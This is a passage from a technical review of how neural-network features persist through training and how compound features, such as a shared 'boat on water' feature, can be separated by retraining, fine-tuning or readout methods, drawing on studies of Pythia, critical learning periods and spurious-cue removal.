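The most detailed evidence on age and breadth comes from Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with public checkpoints. At each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to the final step 143,000, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers. They counted each latent as a feature.

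To match features between neighbouring checkpoints, the experimenters recorded every feature's activations on the same 20,000 positions in a text sample. They then paired the features one to one to maximise the total correlation between their activations, and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counted as persistent if its chain of matches was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features out of 2,408 active at the end, and Pythia-410M had 49 out of 4,114.

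Most of them appeared very early. At step 1,000, after about 1% of training, 73% of the persistent features in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present. The smaller model was still poor at predicting text at that point, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. (The loss in nats is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token.)

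The definition favours early features, since one that first appears after step 40,000 cannot be present at four checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also tried requiring all six checkpoints, and found that 100% of the remaining 37 features in the smaller model were present at step 1,000, which is true by definition. The 73% and 59% are more informative, because under the looser rule a feature could also have first appeared at step 10,000 or 40,000.

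Features whose activity was more widely spread at step 1,000 were more likely to last to the end. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the most widely spread quarter lasted, against 0.6% of the least widely spread quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Some of this gap may come from the measuring tool, because a newly trained dictionary can easily miss a rare feature that the network still has. A classifier using six measurements from step 1,000 ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about four times in five, but only 4 of its top 37 candidates persisted, so it could not reliably identify individual features.

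#### How much the models relied on them

Stecher and colleagues then removed groups of features from all four layers at once by replacing their activations with averages, and measured the rise in loss. They compared the persistent features with two control groups of nearly the same size. One contained broad features that came from the same layers but were stable at fewer than four checkpoints. The other contained narrow features (those with no other features nested inside them), matched by layer and by how often they were active.

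| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 41% of its earlier value. Removing the persistent features did the most damage in both models, though the intervals for the first two groups overlap in the smaller model. In Pythia-410M, removing the narrow features did more damage than removing the broad ones that did not persist, so breadth alone is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a feature.

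Age is not a much better guide for features that people would recognise as concepts. In Pythia-160M, removing 19 persistent features that were hard to interpret raised the loss by 0.91. Many of these responded to things like broken characters and fragments of text encoding. The other 32 persistent features responded to recognisable things such as word endings and discourse markers, so they have more in common with "boat on water", and removing them raised the loss by 0.001.

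By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were somewhere below a persistent feature in a hierarchy of nested activity. These figures are the study's estimate of how much later structure formed around the early features. But the estimate is based on which features are active together, and a narrow feature that is active only where a broad one is active is not necessarily computed from the broad one.

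#### Persistent is not the same as irreversible

The training data never changed in this study. If the text comes from the same source, a feature that is useful at step 1,000 is probably still useful at step 143,000, so its survival does not show that it was impossible to revise.

Two of the results even suggest some flexibility. The persistent features responded to much the same text from step 1,000 onwards, but their directions at that step were little closer to their final directions than random ones would be, and they kept changing for the rest of training. Putting the old directions back into the final dictionaries did about as much damage as removing the features. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate the directions without changing what the features respond to, but they have not tested this.

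In the last layer examined in Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept falling. The same collapse also appeared with a dictionary given ten times the training budget. Evidently, a large reorganisation can happen late in training without any change in the data.

### Features that change while the data stay the same

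In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study the same process in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They judged how much a feature mattered at each checkpoint by estimating how much switching it off would reduce the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this task rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Many of the important early features detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" or "man", while later ones detected more abstract groups, such as plural nouns for people or nouns formed from verbs. New features continued to appear between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy had levelled off.

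These findings conflict less with those of Stecher and colleagues than they first appear to, because the two teams selected features differently. One selected features that lasted, while the other selected features for their effect on a single grammatical task at each checkpoint. A model can keep a small set of stable features and still replace many of the features it uses for a particular task.

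Some features merged in BLOOM during training. At 6 billion tokens it had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English, and by 341 billion tokens it had more detectors shared between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. Further training without a change in the data can thus make features more general, whereas someone trying to separate boats from water would want them to become more specific. Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features by hand, and their dictionaries covered only the middle layer of each model.

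### Strong features and weak ones

The role of strength is easiest to measure when the true features are known. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks in which a fixed random network turned lists of known features into input signals and a fixed rule assigned the labels. A second network, with a narrow hidden layer, learned a series of these tasks, each using different features. Its training also included stored examples from earlier tasks, a common method called replay.

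At intervals, the experimenters gave the network a signal containing a single feature i and recorded the resulting direction wᵢ. They defined the feature's strength R and its overlap S as

R(i) = ‖wᵢ‖ and S(i) = Σ (wⱼ · vᵢ)²

where vᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all the other features. They then fitted an equation that predicts how fast R changes from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared.

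Weak features with a lot of overlap lost strength fastest. Overlap did much less harm to strong features, and sometimes none. Features in crowded directions were most fragile just after they appeared and became steadier later. The total overlap dipped whenever a new task began and then grew again.

The coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, though the signs of the main effects stayed the same. The experiment also measured strength rather than accuracy, and gave every feature the same sparsity.

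In the one-dimensional boat network, A and B each have strength 1/√2 and overlap 1/2, while in a network that separates them, each has strength 1 and overlap 0. The parts of a compound feature therefore look more vulnerable than separate features by these measures, but Wasilewski and colleagues did not make their features correlated. In the old boat data the features are correlated, so an update that strengthens the direction for boats usually strengthens it for water too, and overlap may protect the shared direction.

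Weakness may also make "boat on water" easier to overwrite, but losing the feature would not separate its parts.

### When early training limits later correction

The strongest claim that features can become fixed comes from work on critical learning periods. In animals, these are periods early in life when a temporary sensory problem can cause permanent damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for such periods in an image classifier. They trained it on blurred images for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then on sharp ones for another 160.

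If the training pictures stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as that of a network trained only on sharp pictures. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or none when it began later.

Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures or with shuffled labels recovered quickly, with no lasting harm. Training on pure noise did less damage than training on blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred pictures contain real information but no fine detail, so the network learns to do without detail, whereas noise contains no information about the pictures.

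A network can recover from shuffled labels through changes to its last layer, much like tying an existing compound feature to a new caption. Recovering from blur requires earlier layers to represent details they had never used, which is closer to separating a compound feature. The comparison isn't exact, because a picture of a boat on water contains all the detail needed to recognise the boat, even if using that detail does little to improve the network's performance on the old data.

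Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how strongly a network's output depends on the weights in each layer. In a network trained on blurred pictures, this dependence was concentrated in the top layer. It shifted back to the middle layers if they removed the blur early in training, but stayed in the top layer if they removed the blur late.

#### Why a network may leave a new route unused

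Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a similar effect in networks without nonlinearities, where the mathematics is simpler. Their network had two parallel pathways, a and b, whose outputs were added together. As in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, it learned the data as a set of modes. For a mode of strength s, the last weight in pathway b grows according to

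τ dp_b/dt = q_b^(D−1) × [s − (K_a + K_b)]

Here K_a and K_b are the amounts of the mode that the two pathways already supply, q_b is the size of b's earlier weights, and D is b's depth. The bracketed term is the remaining error. If the experimenters block b early in training, a learns the whole mode and the error falls to zero, so b does not change after they unblock it.

In simulations with four layers per pathway, blocking pathway b for the first 150 epochs left pathway a with every mode. Blocking b partway through training affected only the modes the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, because the factor q_b^(D−1) gives a larger advantage to whichever pathway is ahead.

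The finished network still gave the right outputs. The division of work between the pathways became permanent because no error remained to change it. A compound feature is in a similar position on the old data, since a shared feature for boats and water leaves very little error. New data bring the error back, and related equations describe how quickly training can restore a lost distinction.

However, the error may return only in part. Kleinman and colleagues also found that training on one task can harm learning on the next if the first task's features explain the new data well enough. This might happen with an archive that has only a few boats on land.

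### Slow to change or unable to change

Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage from a long blur. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated their main experiment with another image classifier and found that a higher learning rate repairs most of it. (The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights.)

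In this experiment, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch. After 140 epochs it was about 0.0014, so a network first trained on sharp pictures then took steps about a seventieth as large as a new network would. Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp pictures, and this nearly closed the gap.

Resetting the learning rate worked even better for warm starts, in which a network trains on part of the data before it receives the rest. Such a network often ends up less accurate than one that had all the data from the beginning. Pawlak trained a network first on 1,000 pictures, 2% of the full set, and then on the full set. The warm-started network did worse at the usual learning rate, but resetting the rate removed the difference completely.

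Achille and colleagues also saw a critical period when they held the learning rate constant, so a falling rate isn't the whole explanation. But a constant rate can still be too low to move a network away from its old solution. In Pawlak's tests, restarting the learning rate at a higher value gave better recovery.

One of Pawlak's experiments comes closer to testing a compound feature. Pawlak corrupted the early pictures of only some classes. Even after training on clean data, the network confused these classes with the others, a problem that could be missed by looking only at overall accuracy. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate helped less in this case.

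Comparing a trained network with a new one can help to distinguish a slow revision from an impossible one. If the trained network fails to separate boats from water on the new data, and a new network of the same size also fails, the cause is probably a lack of informative examples or, as in the one-dimensional boat network, a lack of capacity.

If the new network succeeds, the old network probably lags behind because of its history. The experimenter can then train the old network for longer or at a higher learning rate. If it catches up, its compound feature was only slow to change. If it doesn't, the result still applies only to the training methods tried.

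### Whether longer pretraining makes language models harder to revise

Evidence for large language models is less direct, because most studies measure how well a model learns a new task or language rather than whether a particular compound feature separates into its components.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning a first language makes a second one harder to learn later, as it seems to in people. They found no such critical period in ordinary training, and one appeared only when they added a penalty partway through training to make the model less adaptable.

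Much longer training seems to slow later learning a little, an effect called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens each time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

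Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but all of them eventually became slower at learning it. The effects were small, around 1% in the measure of learning speed. Three of the smaller models showed a similar decline when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes in the data are not the only cause.

Larger models lasted longer before the decline began. The experimenters estimated its start as

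T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters outside the word-embedding table and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion parameters this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation beyond the largest model tested. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define plasticity by how much a model improves within a fixed training budget. Their results therefore show slower learning, and cannot show that a model is unable to learn something.

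The order of the training data can matter more when a network has little spare capacity. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on other data before English, using more data for larger models. The earlier training consistently made the models worse at fitting English. This resembles the boat network's need for another dimension, though the experiment did not look for compound features.

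#### More fragile, not more rigid

Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune for a different reason. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was 2% to 3% worse on several tests. They did not see this decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

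The longer-trained model was not resistant to change. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of smaller models and found that the same amount did more damage after longer pretraining. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Someone revising a compound feature in such a model may be able to change it, but with more damage to everything else the model has learned.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace much of this fragility to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. After that, the same fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations more and caused more forgetting. They note that the evidence for the cause is partly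 correlational, but it counts against the idea that pretraining simply freezes features in place.

They also found that a higher learning rate during fine-tuning moved the representations further and caused more forgetting, even among models that fitted the new data equally well. This makes Pawlak's remedy riskier for language models, because a high learning rate may free an old feature but can also damage features that nobody wanted to change.

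Pretraining choices can leave a model more adaptable. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate improves pretraining scores but worsens later adaptation. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models with up to 4 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained with weight decay stronger than the usual 0.1. In one model with a billion parameters and a long training run, 0.1 gave the best pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

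In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, weight decay led small autoencoders to store related words in shared directions. It could therefore make compound features more common, but it could also make a model easier to retrain. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made representations easier to separate with a linear readout, which suggests that the effect on small autoencoders may not carry over to language models.

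## Retraining on data that break the old association

The obvious way to revise a compound feature is to keep training the network on pictures in which boats and water occur independently. This can work, but it may take a long time and may leave the network still using the old association even though its ordinary test scores improve. The outcome depends on how much of the difference between boats and water the network still represents when retraining begins, and on which pictures the new data contain.

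### How a lost distinction grows back

The boat network gives a rough idea of the timing. The calculation below is an illustration and uses a much simpler network than any in practical use. The linear autoencoder now has two hidden dimensions, so it has room for both properties. It uses the same weights W for storing and reading, and training minimises

½ E‖f − WᵀWf‖²

where f is the pair (A, B) and E is the average over the data. Let a be the strength with which W passes on the difference direction, (1,−1)/√2. The network reconstructs a fraction a² of the difference, and gradient descent changes a at the rate

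da/dt = 2λa(1 − a²)

where λ = 1 − r is the variance of the data along that direction. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ, which is 0.1 on the old data (r = 0.95) and 2 on the new data (r = 0). Starting from a = 0.01, the network needs about 46 units of training time on the old data to reconstruct half the difference, but only 2.3 on the new data.

The growth is also proportional to a itself. If a is exactly 0, it never grows, whatever the new data contain. If a is just above 0, it goes through the long plateau and rapid transition that *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) describes. The plateau occurs because the gradient is tiny, even though the error is large, whereas in the critical periods of Kleinman and colleagues, a pathway stays unused because no error remains.

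Without weight decay, extra training on the old data would do no harm, because a would still creep upwards. Weight decay can reverse this. If it shrinks every weight at a rate of 0.2, the equation becomes

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a²) − 0.2a

When a is small, it now shrinks at a rate of 0.1 on the old data and grows at a rate of 1.8 on the new data. Each extra unit of training on the old data therefore adds about 0.06 units to the recovery time. If the new data arrive when a = 0.01, the network takes 2.5 units to reach half of its final reconstruction. If they arrive after another 100 units of training on the old data, it takes 8.1. In a real network, rounding errors and the random choice of training examples would probably keep a from falling that far.

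Because of weight decay, the new data must also include enough pictures that show boats or water but not both. The difference grows only if 2(1 − r) is greater than 0.2, so r must be below 0.9. If boats and water each appear in half of the pictures, r = 1 − 2q, where q is the share of pictures with one but not the other. In the old data q is 2.5%, and in the new data it would have to be above 5%.

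Deeper networks can get stuck even with plenty of such pictures. Ziyin et al. (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, show that weight decay can create bad minima at zero once a linear network has more than one hidden layer. Suppose the difference must pass through three layers of weights, each with strength a. On the new data, a changes at a rate of a²(1 − a³) − 0.2a. Near zero, the growth term shrinks faster than the decay term, so any a below about 0.2 falls back to zero. In this example, the network learns the difference only if the old training left a strong enough trace of it to put a above that threshold.

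### When the association has to reverse

New data may also reverse an association. If most of the new pictures show boats on land in boatyards or water without boats at bathing beaches, water becomes evidence that there is no boat. Psychologists call adapting to such a change "reversal learning".

*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues) derives exact solutions for linear networks that start with knowledge from earlier learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends these solutions and reports that reversal does not succeed in the earlier theory.

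The reason is visible in a network with one weight per layer, whose output is w₂w₁x. On the old data the correct value of w₂w₁ is s, and on the new data it is −s. Gradient descent gives

dw₁/dt = −w₂(s + w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = −w₁(s + w₁w₂)

These equations keep c = w₂² − w₁² constant. If a network began with very small weights, c is close to 0, so its two weights are almost equal. After the switch they shrink together and their product falls from s towards 0. For the product to become negative, one weight would have to change sign, but each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients vanish as the weights shrink. The network stalls at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. In simulations, rounding errors let the network escape, but only after a very long delay.

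If the imbalance c is not 0, the larger weight is still nonzero when the smaller one reaches 0, and the smaller one passes through 0 without stopping. Dominé and colleagues proved that reversal then always succeeds. Even a small imbalance helps a lot, since in the two-weight network with s = 1, making c ten times smaller adds only about 2.3 units to the delay. But weight decay shrinks c along with the weights, so training on the old data for a long time with weight decay could slow a later reversal.

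The theory assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It therefore describes a change in what the inputs predict, but doesn't cover boats and water becoming less correlated. The closest match in the boat example is a readout that has to stop using water as evidence for a boat.

#### Why longer training sometimes helps

By contrast, psychologists have reported that animals can learn a task's reversal in fewer trials if they keep practising the task after mastering it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024), in *Do Mice Grok?*, suggest an explanation based on recordings from four mice that had learned to tell one target odour from hundreds of others. The mice reached near-perfect performance in eight days and then trained for 18 more. During those extra days, their brains' responses to target and non-target odours kept becoming more distinct, although their behaviour did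 not change.

Kumar and colleagues argue that such features can serve the reversed task too. If the features stay fixed and only the readout learns, the squared error on the reversed labels falls as

yᵀ exp(−2Kt) y

where y is the list of old labels and K is a table of how similar the features of each pair of examples are. The error falls faster when examples with the same label have similar features. In a simulation, a small network with trained features quickly learned the reversed odour task by changing only its readout. A network with random features never reached a low error that way.

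The conflict with the linear theory is smaller than it looks, because a readout trained alone has no saddle point at zero. Kumar and colleagues also compared trained features with random ones, which differs slightly from comparing long training with short training. Other researchers have questioned whether the effect holds across species and tasks.

A reversal reuses a direction the network already has, which is the more important limitation for compound features. Extra training on the old data would help the network separate boats from water only if that training had strengthened the difference between them.

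### Which features the new data change

Real layers hold many features, and new data affect some far more than others. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, derive the change for each feature in a simplified model. The hidden layer is h = Σ fᵢwᵢ as before, and a single readout vector p produces the output ŷ = p·h. On average, one step of training with learning rate η changes the direction of feature i by

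Δwᵢ = −η [Σⱼ (p·wⱼ) E(fᵢfⱼ) − E(y fᵢ)] p

Here p·wⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, E(fᵢfⱼ) measures how much features i and j are active together, and E(y fᵢ) measures how well feature i predicts the new label y. The bracket is the average product of feature i's strength and the network's error, ŷ − y.

If a feature never occurs in the new data, both terms are 0 and its direction doesn't change. Masip and colleagues call this the best case because they want networks to remember old tasks. Weight decay can still make the feature fade. In the worst case, a feature often occurs with others that the readout relies on, but its contribution to the label has reversed. Features that occur in the new data without helping to predict the label are also at risk, because preserving them doesn't reduce the training loss.

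These cases have the opposite implication for someone trying to revise a feature, because new data that contain no water provide no training signal to change the water direction.

The equation also shows what kind of labels the new data need. Suppose the task is to estimate A, whether there is a boat. A network with a fully compound feature gives (A + B)/2, so its error is half the difference between A and B. Subtracting the updates for the two features gives

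Δ(w_A − w_B) = η(1 − r)p

The push to separate the two directions is 20 times as strong on the new data as on the old. Unlike in the autoencoder, it is present even when the directions are identical, because the labels depend only on boats.

But the directions move only along p. If the shared direction also lies along p, training ends with w_B at 0, so the layer still represents boats but no longer represents water. Under the definitions used so far, this is removal of one part. Separation would require a training objective that also uses water, such as one with labels for both properties.

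#### Lost capacity and misaligned readouts

Masip and colleagues distinguish two ways in which new training can damage an old feature. It can lose capacity, which they define as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and ½ if it shares its direction with one other feature. It loses capacity by turning towards another feature or, if it already overlaps with others, by becoming weaker. Later layers cannot restore lost capacity. A feature may also keep its capacity but change direction, so that later layers still read it along the old one. Retraining the readout can fix this.

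In tests of the model on five artificial tasks in sequence, forgetting was worst when each feature stayed active in all the tasks but mattered to only one. Adding readouts increased forgetting because each feature then had fewer directions in which no readout could disturb it. Adding linear layers also increased forgetting, even though they did not let the network compute anything new.

For a more realistic case, Masip and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, an image model with the same basic architecture as language models, on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each pair was a separate task with its own output layer. They used crosscoders to track the five most important features of each task.

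Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training continued, but the features' overlap hardly changed. To test whether misaligned readouts caused the drop, Masip and colleagues built a new output layer from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy only for the first pair, so fading was probably the main cause. Two earlier layers gained capacity over the same period. They call these findings preliminary because the results come from one small experiment and depend on the crosscoders.

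### Why clean data can leave an old cue in use

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether fine-tuning stops an image classifier from relying on a spurious cue, a property that predicts the label in the old data but is unrelated to what the label means. They added a small box to some CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. Between 60% and 90% of the images had a box, depending on the version of the old data. They trained a network on each version, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images with no boxes.

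They then tested the network on four kinds of image. The table shows its accuracy when 60% of the old images had boxes. For the last column, the experimenters kept the box but replaced the picture with one from another class, so a network that ignores the box should score no better than chance, about 10%.

| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, wrong picture |
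|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best accuracy on images without boxes, but the network still followed the box whenever there was one.

The equation from Masip and colleagues probably explains this. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so the box feature was inactive and nothing in training pushed it to change. The new data were clean, but they did not contradict the old association. A collection of images of boats on land and empty fields would have the same weakness, because none of them would show water without a boat.

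Lubana and colleagues explain the result through the shape of the loss. They measure the loss along a straight line between the weights before and after fine-tuning, and call the two networks linearly connected if it stays low throughout. They conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, they must rely on different properties of the input. Networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed connected to the old solution and kept using the box, while those fine-tuned at a large rate moved away from that solution and ignored the box.

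Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to leave the old solution on purpose. It adds two terms to the usual loss on the clean images:

- A barrier term picks random points on the line between the old and current weights and pushes the loss there, measured on the old images, towards 1.
- An invariance term brings the average internal representation of each class in the old images closer to its average in the clean ones.

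The method worked very well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the old images had a cue, the revised network still predicted the cue's class for 46.0% of the images whose picture didn't match the cue.

The comparison is also slightly uneven, because connectivity-based fine-tuning used both the old and the clean images, while ordinary fine-tuning used only the clean ones. None of the rival methods trained on images with the box in random places, which would have broken the association directly. The experiment shows that leaving a cue out of the new training data may not stop a network from relying on it, but it doesn't show that ordinary retraining fails when the data include well-chosen counterexamples. It also didn't test whether the cue and the object shared a feature direction, only how much the network relied on the cue.

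### When a new readout is enough

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed freezing the rest of the network and retraining only its last layer, which takes less compute than retraining the whole network. The method can work if the frozen layers already represent the parts of the compound feature separately and only the last layer links them.

In the two-dimensional boat network, if the hidden layer passes on the difference with strength a, a new readout has to multiply it by 1/a to recover it in full. This is easy at a = 0.5, but at a = 0.01 the readout needs a weight of 100, which also multiplies any noise in the activations by 100. At a = 0, no readout can recover the difference, however many new examples it is trained on.

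Last-layer retraining did poorly in the test by Lubana and colleagues, but the images used for retraining had no boxes either. In the SHIFT experiment on gender and profession, switching off latents that fed the classifier greatly improved the classifier without changing the language model. A weak result from one retrained readout therefore doesn't prove that the parts of a compound feature are inseparable.

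*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) supports this with tests on frozen features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one test, UrbanCars, the task is to identify the type of vehicle in a picture, and there are two spurious cues, the background and another object nearby. A plain linear classifier on the CLIP features was right 81.2% of the time overall, but only 38.7% in the worst group of pictures in which both cues were misleading.

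Several existing methods made this worse. They use a language model to name likely cues and then suppress the matching directions. One of them, PRISM, scored 3.2% in the worst group with a trained linear classifier on top, and only 17.7% even when the experimenters named the correct cues. The directions for the two cues had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one probably left part of the other for the classifier to use.

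Mertia and colleagues instead trained a single linear map on the frozen features. They first looked for pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared at least one cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. They trained the map to push these pairs apart and pull together distant pictures of the same class. A linear classifier trained on the mapped features scored 81.2% in the worst group and 90.6% overall.

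Putting a linear map before a linear classifier lets it separate little that it could not separate alone. CLIP must therefore have already represented vehicle type separately enough from both cues, and the plain classifier had learned a poor readout, so retraining the whole model would have been unnecessary.

### What happens in language models

Fine-tuning language models on more data of the old kind can fail similarly. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. They tested it on puzzles whose facts agreed with common sense, puzzles whose facts were swapped to contradict it, and puzzles with meaningless names.

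When trained on 100 examples to answer without writing out its reasoning, the model scored 99.8% on the common-sense puzzles and 61.5% on those with swapped facts. With 90% of the dataset, it scored 100% and 58.0%. The extra examples did not break the association, presumably because their correct answers still matched familiar facts. Training the model to write out its reasoning raised the score on swapped facts to 74.0%.

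Gui and Ji then replaced the events in each puzzle with random capital letters before training. With 100 examples, the model scored 83.8% on swapped facts, and with the larger dataset and written reasoning it reached 93.0%. But another language model made the same kind of replacement in the test puzzles, so the fine-tuned model was never tested on the familiar words. The method bypasses the old association and gives little reason to think that the model has lost it.

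The models showed much less of this bias on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, and ordinary fine-tuning on 90% of the data did about as well there as the new method. Replacing the words is therefore most useful when familiar associations are the problem.

Other methods add a component to a frozen model. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases such as a review classifier that treats any mention of food as a sign of a positive review. It trains a small module to transform the model's representation so that a classifier can no longer identify the concept, in this case food, but another network can still rebuild the original representation. The paper reports gains in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 10 points on film reviews and 2 points on Yelp reviews. Removing the concept conflicts with preserving the original representation, because a perfect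 reconstruction would bring the concept back. The module may therefore hide the concept from one classifier without removing it.

If fine-tuning itself created the association, it may be possible to undo part of the update. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, used singular value decomposition to split the change in weights from fine-tuning into modes, then kept only the strongest 5% to 20%. In three language models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and on four classification tasks, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

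This resembles the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which the strongest modes capture the broadest patterns. However, Sun and Troitskii did not examine the discarded modes directly, so some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. In a test where the spurious cue was the only thing to learn, cutting modes worked only by undoing the fine-tuning altogether. The method also does not obviously help with associations from pretraining, because the weights it returns to already contain them. It needs no new training data, but choosing how many modes to keep required test data with balanced groups.

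### Choosing the data, layers and learning rate

#### How many counterexamples

No single share of counterexamples is enough for every task, but small increases from a very low share can be valuable. Mertia and colleagues varied this share in a task of classifying faces by age group, with a demographic property as the spurious cue. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Counterexamples in the training data | Plain linear classifier | With the learned linear map |
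|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 2% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 95.9% |

With 2% counterexamples, the plain classifier did slightly better than the new method did with 1%. If more counterexamples are easy to collect, collecting them may be worth trying before a more elaborate method. These figures apply to frozen features that were already good. A network that has to learn the distinction almost from scratch will probably need more counterexamples.

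The balance between two kinds of counterexample also matters: pictures of the object without its usual background, and pictures of the background without the object. If the new data add only boats on land, a network can learn that either a boat shape or water means "boat". Pictures of empty water are needed to correct that. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the first kind to preserve correct recognition and the second to discourage false answers. One version of its training sets uses existing photographs. Another, for when suitable photographs are scarce, creates the pictures by masking out the object or the background, though the network may then learn to recognise the mask.

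Mixing the new pictures with old ones can protect other knowledge, but it weakens the signal. In the boat autoencoder with weight decay, the difference grows at a rate of 1.8 when all the pictures come from the balanced new data. The rate falls to 0.28 when a fifth of the pictures are new, and the difference shrinks when fewer than about one in twenty are.

#### Which layers

The probe that distinguishes boats on land from empty water is a sensible guide to which layers to retrain. If it succeeds in the last hidden layer, retraining only the readout is worth trying, since it takes the least compute and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. If it succeeds only in an earlier layer, the layers after that one need retraining. If it fails in every layer, training has to reach the layers that first combine the two properties, and the network may also need more capacity.

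Training more layers gives the network more ways to form the missing direction, but also exposes more old features to change. Experiments by Masip and colleagues suggest that this danger grows with depth. Retraining an entire language model on a narrow set of examples can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

#### Which learning rate

A low learning rate may leave the network close to its old solution. When 90% of the original CIFAR-10 training images had boxes indicating their class, a network fine-tuned at a low rate still predicted the box's class for 90.7% of test images in which the box and picture indicated different classes. A medium rate reduced this to 46.6% and slightly improved accuracy on images without boxes.

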